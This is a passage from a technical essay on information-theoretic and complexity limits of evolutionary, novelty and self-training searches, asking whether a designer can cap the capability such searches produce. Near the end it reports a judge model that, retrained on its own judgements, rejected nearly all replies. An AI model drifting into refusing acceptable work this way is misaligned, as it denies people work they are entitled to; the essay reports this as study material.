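The bound also applies to novelty search, where k is the number of behaviours that the evaluator can tell apart. If the evaluator records only where a maze robot stops on a grid of 100 by 100 squares, each trial supplies at most 13.3 bits. Recording the robot's whole path supplies far more bits per trial, which makes the bound weaker.

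### Matching a 1,000-bit string

Suppose a search must find a hidden string of 1,000 bits, and each candidate's score is the number of bits it gets right. Blind search needs about 2¹⁰⁰⁰ (10³⁰¹) trials on average.

A very simple evolutionary algorithm copies its current string of n = 1,000 bits, flips each bit of the copy with probability 1/n, and keeps the copy if it scores at least as well. The chance that a copy corrects one particular wrong bit and changes nothing else is about 1/(e·n), where e is about 2.718, because that bit flips with probability 1/n and the other n − 1 bits all stay the same with probability about 1/e. If i bits are still wrong, correcting any one of them is an improvement, so the next improvement takes at most about e·n/i trials on average. Adding these waiting times for every i from n down to 1 gives about e·n·ln n, or roughly 19,000 trials. According to *Choosing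 the Right Algorithm With Hints From Complexity Theory* (2021), most classic evolutionary algorithms need on the order of n log n trials or more on this problem.

The information bound is much lower. Each trial returns one of 1,001 possible scores, which gives less than 10 bits of information, so every black-box algorithm needs at least about 100 trials. Paul Erdős and Alfréd Rényi showed in 1963 that a searcher can submit random strings and deduce the hidden one from all their scores together. Doerr gives the best known number of trials for long strings as about 2n/log₂ n, or 200 here. The factor of 2 arises because random strings nearly always score close to 500, so each score carries only about half the information it could. A designer who used the evolutionary algorithm's 19,000 trials to estimate how many the task requires would therefore overestimate almost a hundredfold.

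Changing the score changes the number of trials needed far more. If every string scores 0 except the hidden one, which scores 1, no black-box algorithm does better than trying strings in random order, which takes about 2⁹⁹⁹ trials. The information bound gives a minimum of only 999 because it counts each score as one bit, even though a score of 0 is almost certain in advance and so carries almost no information. At the other extreme, suppose a match in the first position is worth 1 point, in the second 2, in the third 4, and so on. The first score then reveals every bit of the hidden string, and the second trial is correct. The genome and the hidden string are the same in all three versions, yet the number of trials ranges from 2 to 2⁹⁹⁹. A bound that uses only genome length and the number of trials must hold even for the easiest version.

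Black-box complexity also leaves out the computation done between trials. For example, to find the largest group of people in a network who all know one another, a black-box algorithm can use one trial per pair to check whether they know each other, compute the answer from the results, and use one last trial to evaluate it. A network of 1,000 people therefore needs at most 499,501 trials, though the computation may take exponentially long.

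Finally, these lower bounds apply to classes of problems. The black-box complexity of any single problem is one, because some algorithm tries the solution on its first evaluation. A search that starts with imported information may have part of this advantage, and the bound applies only to the information it did not start with.

### What selection can add

A second bound applies to searches that use scores only to decide which candidates to keep, as many evolutionary searches do. Suppose each generation produces N variants of one parent and keeps one of them as the next parent. Random picking would make any particular choice with probability 1/N, while selection makes it with probability at most 1. Over T generations, selection can therefore make any history of the search at most Nᵀ times as likely as random picking would. If random picking would lead to a certain kind of design with probability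 q, selection leads to it with probability at most qNᵀ. If each doubling of probability counts as one bit, selection adds at most log₂ N bits per generation.

The argument doesn't depend on why a design is chosen, so it holds for novelty search and for people. A Picbreeder user who picks one of 15 images adds at most 3.9 bits, and fifty picks add at most 195 bits, however much the user knows. Each time a search picks a parent from an archive of A designs, that pick can add up to log₂ A bits.

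Suppose a toy search has a 512-bit genome and runs for a million generations of 1,024 individuals, with one individual in each generation becoming the parent of the next. It makes about 2³⁰ (a billion) trials. If the scores were useless, its probability of finding one particular genome would be at most about 2⁻⁴⁸². But selection can add up to 10 bits per generation, or 10⁷ bits in total. Specifying a genome takes only 512 bits, which selection could supply in 52 generations. After that, the selection bound doesn't rule out anything the genome can express.

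This search is therefore limited by whether the scores point towards better designs and whether variation produces any for selection to keep, rather than by selection itself. For example, the simple evolutionary algorithm needs only about 8,700 of the billion trials to match a hidden string if partial matches raise the score, but it would almost certainly fail in a billion trials if only the exact string scored.

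### Speed limits in biology

Biologists tried to measure what selection can achieve long before anyone ran such searches. J. B. S. Haldane argued in 1957 that a better version of a gene spreads only if carriers of the old version die or have fewer offspring, which he called the cost of natural selection. Tyler explains in *No Speed Limit For Evolution* that this cost makes it hard for a breeder to select for every desired quality at once.

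Kimura (1961), in *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution*, expressed this cost in bits. He measured genetic information by how improbable an organism's genes would be by chance, and showed that it accumulates at a rate proportional to the fitness a population loses while replacing one gene with another. He estimated that animals have gained about 10⁸ bits, or 12.5 megabytes, in the 500 million years since the Cambrian began.

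Robert Worden derived a similar speed limit in 1995, which he defends in a postscript, *A Speed Limit for Evolution* (Worden, 2022). He counts information in the traits of a whole species. If half its members have blue eyes and half brown, and after many generations all have blue eyes, the species has gained one bit. If each pair has N offspring on average, and two survive to replace their parents, his limit is about log₂(N/2) bits per generation. For sixteen offspring this is three bits, shared across all the animal's traits. Worden expects less than one bit per generation to go to the brain. With 25-year generations, that is less than 80,000 bits, or 10 kilobytes, over the past two million years, during which the human brain expanded greatly.

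David MacKay reached a very different result in 1999. In his model, a genome has G bits, each either good or bad, and fitness is the number of good bits. The population doubles every generation and then loses its less fit half. If children differ from a single parent only by mutation, the population gains at most about one good bit per generation. If children mix the genomes of two parents, it can gain on the order of √G good bits per generation.

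This is because mixing keeps individuals different from one another. In random genomes, the number of good bits varies by about √G/2 around the average, so removing the lower half raises the average by about 0.4√G. Recombining the survivors' genomes restores most of the variation, so the next round of selection can raise the average by a similar amount. If the population is large enough not to lose good bits by chance, a genome of 10,000 bits can go from random to nearly perfect in a few hundred generations, compared with thousands at one bit per generation.

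Worden calls MacKay's additive fitness absurd. He argues that fitness is more like a product than a sum, because a protein's shape depends on its whole sequence, not on a count of good letters, and a chain of chemical reactions needs every enzyme to work. The difference between a product and a sum matters less than it seems, because MacKay's selection uses only the ranking of individuals, and ranking them by a product of positive numbers is the same as ranking them by the sum of their logarithms. The objection holds where a single fault reduces the product to zero, or where the effect of one gene reverses depending on another. Cohen, in *Recombination dramatically speeds up evolution of finite populations*, also found a large gain from exchanging genes, but that model too has fitness changing smoothly. MacKay's result therefore refutes one bit per generation as a universal limit, but it doesn't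 show that a brain could evolve at the faster rate.

### A general bound on accumulation

Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, proved a bound that covers both cases. Imagine many copies of a population evolving with selection and many without it. Let ψ(x) be the probability that a population is in state x with selection, and φ(x) the probability without it, where the state is the list of how common each genotype is. The information that selection has accumulated is D = Σ ψ(x) log₂(ψ(x)/φ(x)), which is zero if selection has made no difference to the probabilities. Their bound on the gain in one generation is

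ΔD ≤ kN⟨C⟩.

Here N is the population size, and k is 1 if each child has one parent and 2 if selection acts on the choice of both parents. C is the cost of selection, and angle brackets denote its expected value. For a population in a given state, C = Σ x_g w_g log₂ w_g, where x_g is the fraction of the population with genotype g and w_g is that genotype's fitness divided by the population's average. If half the population leaves no offspring and the other half leaves twice the average, C is one bit. A species' capacity to reproduce limits C, since no w_g can exceed the largest possible number of offspring divided by the average number.

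The proof covers the standard models of population genetics, with or without recombination, and doesn't require fitness to be additive. The information in the genotypes can briefly grow faster than the formula allows, but in a population that starts with no information, the total never exceeds the sum of the bounds so far.

The bound is N times looser than Kimura's and Worden's, and whether a population can approach it depends on how strong selection is. Suppose one individual in 100 carries a better gene. If only that individual reproduces, the gene takes over in one generation. Without selection, its chance of taking over would have been 1 in 100, so the population gains log₂ 100, or 6.6 bits, at a cost of 6.6 bits. This matches the limit for keeping one of N candidates. Weak selection raises the gene's chance of taking over only slightly above 1 in 100, but gains up to 100 bits per unit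 of cost. Most of the cost of strong selection goes into making the gene spread quickly, which doesn't change the final population. Hledík and colleagues say that the earlier limits were stricter because their derivations left out chance.

For a population of 10,000 with two parents per child and a cost of 0.03 bits, the bound allows 600 bits per generation. At that rate, a million generations would fill about a tenth of the human genome's capacity. Hledík and colleagues think it unlikely that this much information accumulated, because some selection was probably strong and changing conditions may have reversed earlier gains.

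Suppose the better half of the 1,024 individuals in the toy search now breed in pairs. This is one bit of selection, and the bound rises from 10 bits per generation to 2,048, so selection is even less likely to be the binding limit. However, Hledík and colleagues warn that in genetic algorithms, beyond some point, stronger selection speeds up progress over the next few generations but slows it in the long run, because the population loses diversity.

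### How much a genome can maintain

Selection also has to preserve what it has gained. In *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, tried to derive a limit on genome complexity from this requirement. Copying errors damage about one DNA base in 10⁸ per generation. He argued that, at equilibrium, selection must remove harmful mutations as fast as they appear, and that removing each one takes one death. A slightly harmful mutation causes as many deaths as a severe one, because it spreads to more individuals before it kills. With about one bit of selection per generation, mammals could then maintain at most 10⁸ meaningful bases, or 25 megabytes at two bits per base.

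Yudkowsky's simulation didn't reproduce the limit. Another programmer, Wei Dai, rewrote it and found that the amount of information a genome could maintain grew with the inverse square of the mutation rate. An explanation later appeared on LessWrong, the forum that carries the post. A single death can remove many mutations at once, because the individuals with the most mutations are the most likely to die. If all three billion bases of the human genome were meaningful, each child would have about 30 new harmful mutations. If individuals carry m such mutations on average and mating is random, removing the half of the population with the most mutations lowers the average by about √m. Selection can therefore offset the new mutations once m is around a thousand, a tiny fraction of the genome. With perfect selection, the limit rises from 10⁸ bases to about 10¹⁶. Yudkowsky withdrew the calculation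 but not the wider view that evolution gains information slowly.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson raised a different objection in the comments. He imagined a program in which many bits are random, many others are determined by earlier bits, and a programmer chooses only K. Far more than K bits of the finished program may turn out to be useful. Yudkowsky accepted that a species can gain more bits of working DNA than selection supplies, for instance when a gene is duplicated and the copy takes on a new function. He replied that selection must still protect every working base from copying errors.

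Watkins (2008), in *Selective Breeding Analysed as a Communication Channel*, calculated more carefully how much information selection can maintain. He imagines a prisoner who breeds flies to send a message in their genomes, while a friend outside catches one fly and decodes it. The limit is the length of the longest message that can be sent reliably. If each bit mutates with probability u per generation in a population of N, this limit is of the order of (log N)/u without recombination and 1/u² with it. For N = 1,024 and u = 0.001, the limits are around 10,000 and 100,000 bits. Reaching the higher limit requires a very long genome in which selection makes each bit only slightly more likely to be right than wrong.

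The toy search has a much shorter genome, of 512 bits. By an older result that Watkins also derives, the search can maintain every bit exactly if the mutation rate is below about one in 740 per bit, because more than half the children are then perfect copies. A designer who sets the rate much higher may therefore impose a ceiling that does not depend on the number of generations.

### Bits of selection and capability

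These measures compare a search with the same process run without selection, so a result that variation often produces by itself scores close to zero. For example, random typing with an alphabet of 64 symbols produces a particular 100-character sorting program with probability 2⁻⁶⁰⁰, and selection would have to supply about 600 bits to make it likely. If the variation operator instead combines working pieces of earlier programs and writes this program once in every 1,000 attempts, a generation of 1,024 variants will contain it about two times in three, and picking it out takes only 10 bits. A language model that rewrites code can be such an operator. Evolvability theory studies when evolution can reach useful designs in a reasonable number of trials.

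A designer would need to know q, the probability that the search produces a capable program without selection, to turn a limit on selection into a limit on capability. The designer could test this by turning selection off and counting the runs that produce a capable program. If a million such runs produce none, the designer can be 95 per cent confident that q is below three in a million, so selection would have to supply at least 18 bits. The selection bound allows the toy search that many bits in two generations. The bound would exclude capable programs over the full million generations only if q were below 2 to the power of minus 10 million, and no feasible number of test runs could show that.

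## Theory: problems that selection solves slowly or not at all

Selection could fill the toy search's 512-bit genome in 52 generations if the scores point towards better designs. On some problems they don't, and for a few of these there are proofs that a search will almost certainly fail within any realistic budget. These proofs come closest to real budget ceilings. But each assumes that something stays fixed, such as the target, the kind of feedback or the way of making variations, and an open-ended search may be able to change it.

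### Valiant's model of evolvability

In *Evolvability*, Valiant (2009) asked which mechanisms can evolve in a realistic time with a realistic population. In his model, an organism has a circuit that reads n yes-or-no conditions, such as whether each of n proteins is present, and gives a yes-or-no response. Every combination of conditions x has a best response f(x). The circuit r earns +1 each time it gives the best response and −1 otherwise. Its performance is the average, Σ f(x) r(x) D(x), where D(x) is the probability of meeting the conditions x. A perfect circuit scores 1, and random guessing scores 0 on average.

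In each generation, mutation produces a limited set of variants, and each variant's score comes from a limited number of experiences. If some variants beat the current circuit by more than a set tolerance, one of them replaces it. Otherwise the next circuit is a variant with about the same score, possibly the unchanged circuit. Valiant calls a class of functions evolvable if this process, from any starting circuit, reaches a performance above 1 − ε with probability above 1 − ε. The numbers of variants, experiences and generations must all be polynomial in n and 1/ε, so they may grow like n² or n⁶ but not like 2ⁿ.

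Valiant proved that evolution can find any rule of the form "conditions 3, 8 and 20 all hold" if all combinations of conditions are equally likely. With n possible conditions, mutations that add, remove or swap one condition give about n² variants, and the number of generations grows only slightly faster than n. The amount of experience required can still be very large, even though it grows polynomially. His proof uses on the order of (n/ε)⁶ experiences to score a variant, where ε is the allowed shortfall from perfect performance. For n = 100 and ε = 0.1 that is 10¹⁸ experiences, although evolution may need far fewer.

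### Parity

Valiant also showed that the parity functions, a simple class, cannot evolve in this model. For example, a lamp might be connected to some of 100 switches and be on when an odd number of the connected switches are up. The search has to predict from the switches whether the lamp is on, and a candidate's score depends only on how often it is right over random settings.

Suppose that only switches A and B are connected, and compare candidates that watch one of them:

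| A | B | Lamp | Prediction from A alone | Prediction from B alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| down | down | off | off | off |
| down | up | on | off | on |
| up | down | on | on | off |
| up | up | off | on | on |

Each candidate is right in two rows out of four, which is no better than chance. Finding A therefore does not improve the score until the search has also found B. If 50 switches are connected, a guess that includes only 49 of them still does no better than chance. The prediction is wrong whenever an odd number of the misjudged switches are up, which is the case in exactly half of all settings.

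A candidate could be a neural network rather than a guess at the wiring. But the squares of any yes-or-no function's correlations with all 2¹⁰⁰ parity functions add up to 1, so it can have a correlation above 0.01 with at most 10,000 of them. Suppose the toy search makes its billion trials and can't distinguish correlations below 0.01 from zero. Its candidates then correlate detectably with at most about 10¹³ of the 10³⁰ possible wirings. If someone chose the wiring at random, the probability that any candidate scores detectably above zero is at most about one in 10¹⁷.

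This budget ceiling applies to every search that learns only from such scores, including one with an archive. The information bound for searches that learn from their scores grows exponentially with the number of trials, but here it grows only linearly because nearly every score is the same. The number of switches matters a lot, because with 20 switches there are only about a million wirings and the toy search could try them all.

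The general proof comes from Michael Kearns's work on statistical queries. A learner in this setting can request the approximate average of any quantity computed from an input and its correct answer, but never sees individual examples. Kearns proved that learning parity this way takes exponentially many queries. Evolution in Valiant's model has even less information to work with, because selection depends only on how well each candidate correlates with the target. Feldman (2010), in *A Complete Characterization of Statistical Query Learning with Applications to Evolvability*, reports his earlier proof that evolvability is equivalent to learnability from these correlational queries, or from all statistical queries if performance is measured differently. Parity therefore cannot evolve efficiently in either case, whatever the encoding and mutations.

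The measure of performance can determine whether other functions can evolve. Kanade (2011), in *Computational Bottlenecks for Evolvability*, cites Feldman's result that linear separators, which answer yes when a weighted sum of the inputs exceeds a threshold, cannot evolve under every distribution of inputs, even to an accuracy slightly better than guessing. Paul Valiant (2011), in *Distribution Free Evolvability of Polynomial Functions over all Convex Loss Functions*, showed that linear functions and polynomials of fixed degree can evolve under every distribution when the output is a number, in which case a nearly right answer can score higher than one that is far off.

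### Richer feedback and intermediate targets

Parity is easy for a learner that sees individual examples. Each setting of the switches and the resulting lamp state give one equation in 100 unknowns, and about 110 random examples nearly always determine the wiring. An evaluator that reports which test cases a candidate failed therefore takes the search outside Valiant's model. So does a candidate that can learn during its own trial. The search then only has to find a short program that solves equations, rather than the wiring itself.

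A sequence of targets can also avoid the limit. Suppose the lamp is connected to 50 switches, but the environment first rewards predicting a lamp connected to only one of them, then a lamp connected to that one and a second, and so on. The search needs at most 100 candidates for the first lamp, 99 for the second, and 3,775 in total for all 50. Valiant calls this "evolvable target pursuit" and argues that it can build circuits of any complexity, as long as each layer is useful by itself. But in this example, the sequence of lamps reveals the wiring one switch at a time. An open-ended search that invents its own tasks might find a helpful sequence, but the theory gives no estimate of how often that happens.

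### Hard fitness landscapes

Unlike parity, some problems reward every small step towards a solution but require too many steps. Kaznatcheev (2019), in *Computational Complexity as an Ultimate Constraint on Evolution*, models these problems as fitness landscapes, which assign a fitness to every genome. A local peak is a genome that no single mutation can make fitter, though higher peaks may exist elsewhere. Kaznatcheev shows that on some landscapes, which he calls hard, reaching even a local peak takes an infeasible amount of time. Biologists had traditionally assumed that natural selection takes a population to one quickly.

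On a smooth landscape, each mutation is either always helpful or always harmful, so a population that takes only uphill steps needs at most n of them. This bound can fail when one gene determines whether a change in another is helpful. Kaznatcheev's first hard examples are fairly mild, because no two genes reverse each other's effects, and such landscapes have only one peak. His earlier paper, *Complexity of evolutionary equilibria in static fitness landscapes* (2013), finds that a population taking random uphill steps needs, on average, roughly e to the power of the cube root of n steps, even though a path of fewer than n uphill steps leads to the peak from every genome. If the unstated constant in the exponent is 1, this means about 3,000 steps for the toy search's 512 bits, which it can easily run, but about 10⁴³ for a million bits.

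Landscapes with many peaks can be worse. Kaznatcheev proved, without relying on unproven assumptions, that even when each gene's contribution depends on only two other genes, some landscapes have genomes from which every uphill path is exponentially long. He also showed that if finding a local peak is hard for computers in general, as most researchers believe, then no evolutionary process can do it quickly on all these landscapes, even with recombination, random drift or downhill steps.

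Kaznatcheev and Volgering (2026), in *All ascents exponential from valued constraint graphs of pathwidth three*, looked for the simplest landscapes that are hard for every uphill search. If the interactions between a genome's n bits form a tree, no uphill path is longer than n(n + 1)/2 steps, or 131,328 for 512 bits. They constructed a landscape with slightly more interaction, a chain of eight-bit blocks, on which every uphill path from a certain starting genome is exponentially long. If each block doubles the length of the climb, a 512-bit genome, which has room for 64 blocks, needs on the order of 10¹⁹ steps.

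However, a search that doesn't climb can solve this landscape easily. Each term in the fitness function involves at most three bits, so the scores of all genomes with three or fewer 1s are enough to calculate the score of every other genome. For 512 bits there are about 22 million such genomes, well within the toy search's billion trials. A computer can then find the highest peak quickly by working along the chain, considering at most four bits at once. The ceiling of 10¹⁹ steps therefore applies only to uphill search and is a very poor estimate of what other searches can do.

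Hardness doesn't produce a plateau either. According to Kaznatcheev, the advantage of the best nearby mutants on a hard landscape cannot shrink exponentially fast. It has to follow a power law, a pattern that long-term evolution experiments have associated with unbounded growth in fitness. Fitness soon levels off if the gain per step halves every thousand steps, but if the gain shrinks in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of steps so far, every tenfold increase in steps adds about the same amount. Fitness can therefore keep rising for longer than anyone could watch, even though the landscape is finite. A designer cannot tell from steady progress whether the absolute ceiling is near or far.

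These theorems also do not limit how fit a population becomes before it reaches a peak. A genome partway up a high slope may be far more capable than one on top of a low peak. We also do not know how many real landscapes are hard. *The Time Scale of Evolutionary Innovation* (Chatterjee, Pavlogiannis and colleagues, 2014) found that adaptation takes exponential time on many theoretical landscapes, even with broad slopes that lead towards the target. But the experiments that Kaznatcheev reviewed in 2013 had mapped at most nine genes at a time, too few to reveal a climb that becomes long only for large genomes.

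### Novelty search and archives

Search without an objective needs a separate analysis because it has no peak to climb. Doncieux and colleagues (2019) argue in *Novelty Search* that novelty search in the long run behaves like uniform random search over behaviours, which is very different from drawing genomes at random. In a maze divided into 10,000 squares, for example, most random controllers might drive a robot into the nearest wall, so random genomes would rarely reach the far corners. Novelty search would eventually visit all the squares about equally often. With uniform sampling, reaching every square at least once would take about 98,000 trials.

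This result suggests a limit on what novelty search can find. If a behaviour is described by ten numbers, each with 100 possible values, there are 10²⁰ behaviours, and a billion uniform trials would have only a one in 10¹¹ chance of finding a particular one. But the result describes where the search ends up, not how long it takes to get there or what it finds first. Doncieux, Paolo and colleagues (2020) also suspect that novelty search continues to favour genomes whose offspring behave in varied ways, even after it has spread across the whole behaviour space. And two programs with the same recorded behaviour can differ in capability, for example if the record contains only the place where each program's robot stopped.

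More has been proved about quality-diversity algorithms. The most common is MAP-Elites, which divides the possible behaviours into cells and stores the best design found for each. *Runtime Analysis of Quality Diversity Algorithms* (2023) separately analyses how long a simple version of MAP-Elites takes to find the best design overall, to fill every cell, and to find the best design for every cell.

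An archive's usefulness can depend heavily on how its cells are chosen. Suppose the genome has 1,000 bits and only the string of all 1s scores. An evolutionary algorithm that looks only at the score has nothing to guide it. Suppose the search also keeps an archive with one cell for each possible number of 1s, which makes 1,001 cells. In each trial it copies the design from a randomly chosen filled cell and flips each bit of the copy with probability 1/1,000. It picks the design with the most 1s at least once in 1,001 trials on average, and if i bits of that design are still 0, the copy gains a 1 with probability at least about i/2,718. Adding up the expected waiting times gives an average of at most about 20 million trials to reach the target. If the target is an arbitrary string with 500 ones, the same archive is of little use, because about 10²⁹⁹ strings share the target's cell and none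 of the others scores.

The published proofs use problems where good archive cells are available. *Theoretical Analysis of Quality Diversity Algorithms for a Classical Path Planning Problem* (2024) proves that MAP-Elites efficiently finds the shortest routes between all pairs of points in a network. If the archive has a cell for each pair, the best route from A to B can become the first part of the best route from A to C. *Quality-Diversity Algorithms Can Provably Be Helpful for Optimization* (2024) proves an advantage over an ordinary population-based evolutionary algorithm on two kinds of problem. One is set cover, which includes tasks like choosing the fewest fire stations that protect every street. An archive that keeps the best set of stations of each size can extend a small set that an ordinary population might have discarded.

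The same paper describes an earlier proof for packing the most valuable items into a knapsack, which relies on carefully designed cells. In all these cases, someone who understood the problem chose the cells so that the best design for one cell is a useful part of the best design for another. An archive therefore helps when its cells contain such stepping stones. It cannot avoid the parity bound, because a description of what a candidate does gives no information about a hidden wiring.

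### Changing the encoding

How hard a landscape is to search depends on which designs are neighbours, and changing the encoding changes the neighbours of every design. *Simple Genetic Operators are Universal Approximators of Probability Distributions* (Meyerson, Qiu and Miikkulainen, 2022) shows how much difference this makes. In one of its problems, the search must find two hidden blocks of n/2 bits each. A string that contains both blocks scores n. Any other string scores the number of bits it matches in the better of its two blocks, so once the search has found one block, progress on the other earns nothing until that block is complete too.

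With a direct encoding, where the genome is the string itself, the search takes on the order of 2ⁿ steps or more. In the program encoding, the genome is a small program containing two separate strings and two switches. The search can perfect one block in each string and then combine them by flipping a switch, which takes little more than n³ steps. For n = 64, 2ⁿ is about 10¹⁹ and n³ is about 260,000. In 100 runs of up to two million evaluations, the program encoding always found both blocks, while the direct encoding never scored more than half the maximum.

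Meyerson and colleagues also proved more generally that, with suitable programs or neural networks as genomes, for any desired distribution of offspring there are two parents that produce it to any chosen accuracy. For example, two programs that both output only 0s can have a one-in-four chance of producing a child that outputs only 1s. One recombination can therefore do what would take another search arbitrarily many steps. However, the theorem shows only that such parents exist. A search still has to find them, and in the constructions they already contain the designs that their offspring will express.

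In the experiments, the researchers fixed the program's structure in advance, and the search adjusted only the bits inside it. The structure, two strings and a way of combining them, helps greatly on a problem with two blocks, so fixing it gave the search information about the problem that it did not have to find. Meyerson and colleagues reply that a search could try every structure of that size, which multiplies the computation required by a constant. But the constant can be enormous. If a structure takes 100 bits to describe, there may be 2¹⁰⁰ structures to try.

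### The no-free-lunch theorem

David Wolpert and William Macready proved the best-known general limit on search in 1997. All searches that never repeat a trial perform equally well when averaged over every possible way of assigning scores to a finite set of candidates, so none beats blind search. This is because, in that average, the scores seen so far carry no information about the rest. For example, if each of eight candidates scores 0 or 1, trying seven of them narrows the 256 possible assignments to two, one in which the eighth scores 0 and one in which it scores 1.

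The theorem sets no ceiling for problems with structure, because it averages over all assignments of scores to genomes, and almost all of these are patternless. If each 1,000-bit genome scores 0 or 1, there are 2 to the power of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ assignments. Only about 2 to the power of eight million different evaluators fit in a megabyte, and most evaluators that people write are far from a random choice even among those. The theorem does imply that an algorithm that beats blind search on one problem, as the simple evolutionary algorithm does on the 1,000-bit string, must do worse than it on some other assignments. The advantage therefore comes from a match between the algorithm and the problem.

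Even the average case isn't much of an obstacle, because if the scores are patternless, a million trials will on average find a candidate in about the top millionth of the search space. Searches fail on the parity and hidden-string problems because the target is so rare.

### Hard targets and capable programs

The results on parity and hard landscapes rule out particular targets, but a designer wants to rule out a level of capability, which many different programs may reach. To use these results for that purpose, the designer would have to show that every program at that level must contain the solution to a hard problem.

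Selection does not help with some tasks. Suppose a program has to open a lock with a random 128-bit key, and a wrong key earns no partial credit. A search that makes a billion attempts succeeds with a probability of about 2⁻⁹⁸, whatever its archive or encoding.

General problem-solving doesn't require a secret of this kind. Natural selection could not feasibly produce an animal born knowing the wiring of one particular 100-switch lamp if the only feedback were how often the animal predicted the lamp's state correctly. But it did produce people, who can work out the wiring of any such lamp from about 110 examples with pen and paper.

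## Theory: how much an environment can teach

It is easy to prove that a simple environment limits the description length of the minds a search can produce, but this bound barely limits their skill. A designer therefore cannot rely on a simple environment to limit how skilled those minds become.

### Simple worlds and short policies

A policy is a rule that picks an action in every situation. Suppose an environment has finitely many states and actions, runs for a fixed number of steps, and has a program that computes the consequences of each action and the final score. A second program, the planner, can compute the best policy from the environment's program alone. It finds the best action for every state with one step left, uses the results to find the best action with two steps left, and so on back to the start. It breaks ties alphabetically.

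The same planner works for every such environment, so the environment's program and the planner together describe the best policy. Writing K for description length, this gives

K(best policy) ≤ K(environment) + c,

where c is roughly the length of the planner. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, give the general rule behind this, K(f(x)) ≤ K(x) + K(f) + c. Processing an object with a program f can add no more than the length of f to its description, plus a constant.

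Go shows how little this excludes. Suppose the rules take 10,000 bits to write as a program and the planner takes 5,000. A perfect Go player then has a description length of at most about 15,000 bits, or less than two kilobytes. Nobody can run this player, because the planner works through all of the roughly 2 × 10¹⁷⁰ legal positions on a full-sized board. But AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, reached superhuman play at Go and chess by playing against itself, starting from the rules. Its network takes up megabytes, but its description length is also small because the rules, the training program and the random seed are enough to reproduce it.

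The bound is also only an upper limit, so an environment with a long description may still have a simple best policy. For example, a room whose wallpaper shows a million coin tosses takes about a million bits to describe, but the best policy for leaving it may be to walk to the door.

### Environment generators

Many open-ended searches use a generator, a program that turns a list of numbers into an environment. If the numbers take up b bits, the generator can produce at most 2ᵇ environments. For example, if ten eight-bit numbers describe the gaps and stumps on an obstacle course, the generator can produce at most about 10²⁴ courses.

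This variety adds little description length. The i-th environment takes only about log₂ i bits to specify once the generator is given, as with the designs that a search produces. The billionth course therefore adds about 30 bits, and so does the best policy for it. The 25 billion task variants available to AdA differ by at most 35 bits. A single policy that does best on average across all the courses needs no index, so its description length exceeds the generator's by at most a constant.

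Difficulty can grow much faster than description length. Consider a generator whose i-th environment is Go on an i by i board. Going from i = 9 to i = 19 adds about one bit to the description, while the number of possible arrangements of stones and empty points rises from 3⁸¹ to 3³⁶¹. A designer who wants an absolute ceiling on difficulty therefore has to limit the environments themselves, for instance by fixing the largest board, rather than only count the generator's bits. That count also becomes very large if the generator includes a pretrained language model, because the model's weights are then part of its description.

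### Information in a genome about its environment

A useless random genome counts as complex when complexity is measured by description length. The physicist Christoph Adami and Nicolas Cerf proposed a different measure, physical complexity, in *Physical Complexity of Symbolic Sequences*. It counts only the information that a genome holds about its environment.

In practice, researchers estimate physical complexity from a population that has had time to adapt. Each position in a DNA sequence holds one of four letters, so it can store up to two bits. If every surviving organism has the same letter at a position, selection is presumably protecting it, and the position counts for two bits. If all four letters are equally common, the position counts for zero bits. A position counts for 2 − H bits, where H = −Σ p log₂ p and p is the share of the population with each letter. The physical complexity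 is the sum over all positions, if the positions vary independently of one another.

The toy search's genome has 512 positions of one bit each. If the adapted population agrees on 300 positions and is evenly split between 0 and 1 at each of the other 212, its physical complexity is 300 bits, out of a maximum of 512.

In a fixed environment, physical complexity rises as genomes store more information about their surroundings. Adami and Cerf note that a change in the environment usually reduces it, because some of the stored information no longer applies. They call a genome's complexity meaningless without reference to an environment. *How can we measure the information created by natural selection?* (2025) objects that physical complexity refers to the environment in general, so it may include features that don't affect fitness. The measure also doesn't depend on what the information does,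 so 300 bits that help a robot keep its balance count as much as 300 bits that let it learn.

### Closed training loops

Some searches use no environment. For example, a language model can write its own problems, answer them and train on the answers. An inequality from information theory limits what it can learn about the outside world this way.

Let X be what is to be learned, for example the wiring of the lamp with 100 switches from the parity problem. If every wiring is equally likely, X contains 100 bits. The mutual information I(X;Z) is the number of bits by which knowing the model Z reduces the uncertainty about X. A model that has learned from 40 random examples has about 40 bits of information about X, since each example shows the lamp's response to one setting of the switches and rules out half of the remaining wirings.

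Now let the model Z₁ generate training data and use it to train a successor Z₂, without looking at the lamp again. The information about X in both models together can be added up in two ways:

I(X;Z₁) + I(X;Z₂|Z₁) = I(X;Z₂) + I(X;Z₁|Z₂).

The term I(X;Z₂|Z₁) is the information about the wiring that the second model adds to the first. It is zero because the second model depends only on the first and on random numbers unrelated to the lamp. The last term cannot be negative, so I(X;Z₂) ≤ I(X;Z₁). This is the data-processing inequality. No successor will contain more than 40 bits of information about the wiring, however many rounds the loop runs.

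Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, use this argument to explain why language models often get worse when they train on their own output. In one case from their own work, a judge model had to infer from a conversation what the user wanted and decide whether a reply met those wishes. They trained it repeatedly on its own earlier judgements, using the same replies each time. It accepted fewer replies in every round and ended up rejecting nearly all of them, although each round's criticisms looked reasonable.

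Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, argue that a model which sets its own tasks and marks its own answers may be learning to agree with itself rather than becoming more competent. But they also show that such a loop needs little outside data to correct its errors. In their simple model, each round mixes a fraction α of real data with the model's own output, which multiplies what remains of the initial error by 1 − α. If α falls from 1/2 to 1/3, 1/4 and so on, only one per cent of the error remains after 99 rounds, and it keeps shrinking towards zero. About half of the error never goes away if α falls faster, as 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on.

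Few working systems are closed in this sense. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, a survey by Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026), counts a system as self-improving even if it uses outside verifiers or teacher models, as long as the loop runs without continuous human supervision. The data-processing bound applies to such a system only if the verifier's contribution is included.

### The accuracy of the evaluator

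Li and colleagues include it by adding an outside signal S, such as a test result:

I(X;Zₜ₊₁) ≤ I(X;Zₜ) + I(X;S|Zₜ).

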